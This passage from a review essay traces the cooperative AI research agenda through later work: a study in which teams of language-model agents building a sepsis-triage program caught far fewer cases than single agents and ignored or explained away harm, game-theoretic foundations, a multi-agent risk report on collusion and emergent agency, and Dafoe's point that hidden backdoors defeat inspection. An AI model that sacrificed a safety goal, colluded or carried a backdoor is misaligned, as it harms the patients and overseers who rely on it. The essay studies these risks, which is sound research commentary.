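The move from Melting Pot to Concordia largely supports Shah's doubt. Within three years, researchers known for multi-agent reinforcement learning were testing agents that started from a language model. Most of the recent experiments on negotiation, shared resources and pricing described above also use language models. The two methods can be combined, since a developer can take a language model and train it further by reward alongside other agents. Shah was right about the starting point, but it is still unclear how much training with others an agent needs after that.

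*Aligning AI Teams* gives reason to think that judging agents one at a time is not enough. It follows up Shen and colleagues' finding that teams of agents followed ethical specifications less closely than single agents did. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the team, one agent acted as project manager and split the work among eight coders. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less.

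No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of those 28. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, so treating only 27 patients with sepsis and discharging everyone else would still have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those of a single agent using the same model, and the table shows the difference.

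| Anthropic model | Change in share of cases caught |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | about −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

On this task, the more capable models had larger gaps, though Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. Transcripts suggested that responsibility had become diffuse. Coders kept to their own part of the program, often never ran the whole thing, and ignored or explained away harm they would have fixed if working alone. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of them, with authority to change anyone's code.

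The study shows that an agent that behaves well alone can stop doing so when nine copies of it divide the work, and that an assigned role can restore the good behavior without retraining. This doesn't refute Shah's suggestion, because the developer had trained these models to behave well with a single user, and human judges could instead rate how agents behave in a team. The agents also shared one goal, so the study doesn't apply to bargaining or betrayal.

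The same paper cites the agenda only once, in a list of research on cooperation in game theory and reinforcement learning, which it calls "a separate line of work". Its questions come from Shen and colleagues and from the sociology of organisations. The paper doesn't use the agenda's headings, although they would have fitted the results quite well, since a written specification and a safety lead are institutions in the agenda's broad sense and a group chat is communication. Measuring the agenda's influence by counting citations would give this paper the same weight as one that had built its whole programme on the 2020 proposal.

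### Theory for agents unlike people

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) built on the proposal in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. They cite the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary for the aim of designing cooperative AI, but focus on advanced AI agents and use game theory as their main tool. They argue that game theory needs new foundations for this purpose because someone can copy an AI agent, read its code, wipe its memory or run it in a simulation, none of which can be done to a person.

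In a talk about the paper *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer called the usual notion of an agent in AI "very anthropomorphic". In his slides for another talk, he illustrates the point with a network of self-driving cars and asks whether it is one agent or many. The cars could pool all their data while each acts for its owner, or they could share a single goal but keep their data private. The boundaries between people are mostly natural, but software designers have to choose where one agent ends and another begins, and some choices will make cooperation easier.

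Conitzer and Oesterheld also give an example that sharpens the agenda's point about alignment. Two AI agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. People care only about the quality of the service, which equals the quality of its worse part. Each agent cares about this too, but gets an extra 4 points for choosing the lower quality, or 2 points if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other would then do best to drop to 5, and so on. An agent gains by going one lower from any tie above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

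A bonus of 4 is not small when the best quality is 7, but the same reasoning works if quality runs from 0 to 1,000. The agents then want almost exactly what people want and still deliver nothing. Loyal assistants failed in the builders' game because they served rivals, whereas here both agents nearly serve the same people. The failure still depends on the tiny conflict created by the bonus, because without it both agents would prefer the highest quality and neither would gain by undercutting.

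Much of their agenda concerns what could rescue such agents. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself, which makes the same choice as it does with probability s. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do. With the 2020 agenda's payoffs, it then expects s − 0.5(1 − s) from cooperating and 1.5(1 − s) from defecting, so it cooperates if

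s − 0.5(1 − s) > 1.5(1 − s), which means s > 2/3.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. One agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the theory recommends defecting even against a perfect copy. Philosophers have debated this theory and a rival theory for decades. People rarely face copies of themselves, but near-copies of an AI assistant may face each other every day on behalf of different customers, so a designer may have to choose between the theories.

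Simulation can also create trust. In one game, player 1 may give player 2 $10, which triples on the way, and player 2 may then send some back. An ordinary selfish player 2 keeps all $30, so player 1 gives nothing. Now suppose player 1 first runs a simulation of player 2 and gives the money only if the simulated player returns a certain amount, r. When player 2 sees $30 arrive, it can't tell whether it is the real player or the simulation. Let p be its probability of being the simulation. If it is, paying earns its real counterpart 30 − r, provided the counterpart also pays. If it is real, paying costs r. So paying is better if

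p(30 − r) > (1 − p)r, which means p > r/30.

If player 1 always runs one simulation, p is 1/2, player 2 will return anything up to $15, and both players gain. If player 1 runs a simulation only half the time and otherwise gives blindly, p depends on how to reason when you don't know which copy you are, which philosophers dispute. One school puts p at 1/3 and another at 1/4, so player 2 would return at most $10 or $7.50, and player 1 would make no profit either way. Conitzer and Oesterheld want theory that settles such cases, because an agent that miscalculates its probabilities will make worse decisions.

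Conitzer and Oesterheld also want more work on how agents settle on a good equilibrium. Any equilibrium is good enough in a two-player zero-sum game, but in mixed-motive games some equilibria are far better than others, and standard learning methods tend to find mutual defection.

The 2020 paper led to the foundation, which helped pay for Conitzer's laboratory, and Conitzer and Oesterheld thank both the foundation and its backer for support. The ideas are older than the paper, since Oesterheld's program for robust cooperation dates from 2018 and Tennenholtz's program equilibrium from 2004. The agenda brought this work money and a shared name, but the work omits most of the agenda's material on people, including the tools for helping them cooperate that Shah had liked best.

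### From shared gains to shared dangers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, is the foundation's first technical report. Its 44 authors, led by Lewis Hammond, include three authors of the 2020 agenda (Hughes, Leibo and Larson). Clifton, whom the 2020 agenda had not cited, was among the organisers, so the two lines of work had joined by 2025. Conitzer, Oesterheld and Schroeder de Witt also took part.

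The 2020 agenda focused on how agents could improve their joint welfare, while the 2025 report focuses on how groups of agents go wrong. The report sorts these failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate by agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate by agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as in a market. Collusion is one of the report's three categories, whereas the 2020 agenda discussed it near the end as a possible side effect of success.

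The report then lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Some of them correspond to the agenda's four headings.

| 2020 agenda | Nearest part of the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Understanding and communication | Information asymmetries, including deception and failed bargaining |
| Commitment | Commitment and trust, including threats and mistaken commitments |
| Institutions | Mostly remedies, such as norms and the governance of agents |
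| No heading of its own | Network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency, multi-agent security |

Most of the new material is in the last row. Errors can spread through a network of agents, agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops, and a group can acquire abilities or goals that no member has. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face closely fits the last of these, since the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A scheme organized around what each agent needs in order to cooperate doesn't obviously cover such a case.

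The treatment of commitment has changed most. The agenda mainly called for better commitment devices, while warning that they could be used to make threats. The 2025 report lists "limiting commitment power" and keeping humans involved among its research directions. The foundation's own programme thus came to include Kokotajlo's worry about commitment races.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as help with coordination and wider sharing of AI's gains. They meant to complement other work, and regulators and developers can act more easily on a list of dangers than on a general hope for joint welfare. But readers who first learn about the subject from this report could think cooperation is mainly a safety problem. The report also doesn't establish how likely each failure is. They call for new ways to detect these risks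 because developers mostly test AI systems in isolation.

It cites the 2020 paper, along with several other works, to support the claim that aligning each agent with its own principal won't prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. This is a more substantial use than a mention in a list of related research. Three shared authors and a foundation that the 2020 paper inspired also connect the two works.

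### Dafoe's later view

Dafoe later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he returned to the hypothesis that broadly improving cooperative skill does more good than harm. He said "I think it's probably true", and called cooperative skill a dual-use capability because it also helps antisocial groups. His position was much the same as in the 2020 agenda, and he stated it with the same caution.

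Dafoe's main new argument there concerns what he calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. The hypothesis is that AGI will become so good at cooperating that it solves the world's coordination problems as a by-product. If so, researchers could concentrate on alignment and leave coordination problems to AGI. Dafoe thinks most people expect AI to be better at cooperating than humans, and he gives reasons to doubt this.

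He points out that people resemble each other. They share a biology and much of a culture, can often read each other's faces, and want a fairly narrow range of things. Two bargaining democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems might have much stranger goals. Few people would bet a whole company on an even chance of doubling its value or losing everything, but a system that valued each extra dollar equally would be indifferent to that bet. An agent facing such a system could badly misjudge which risks the system would take.

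One reply is that AI systems could inspect each other's inner workings. Dafoe doubts that a bargainer would allow it, and adds that inspection might not help. A developer can hide a backdoor in a model, a small feature that makes it behave completely differently when it meets a certain signal. An agent that read the rest of the model correctly would still be wrong about how the model would behave. This seriously weakens the hope that readable programs will make promises credible, because the programs in those proofs are a few lines long, too short to hide anything in, while a neural network has billions of numbers. Dafoe's argument shows that extraordinary cooperation between machines isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that machines will cooperate worse than people, which he suggests only as the strong version of the case.

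Dafoe defended the broader hypothesis by comparing cooperation to trade, which can hurt people it leaves out but, in his view, has eventually benefited virtually everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because countries have laws against cartels and fraud, and nobody has yet built the equivalents for AI agents. Wiblin raised the harder case of factory farming, where the suffering of animals, which can't negotiate, may outweigh the gains from humans becoming much better at cooperating with each other. Dafoe accepted this as an example of exclusion and added that people may be left out too if AI systems can deal with each other at machine speed and in their own vocabulary.
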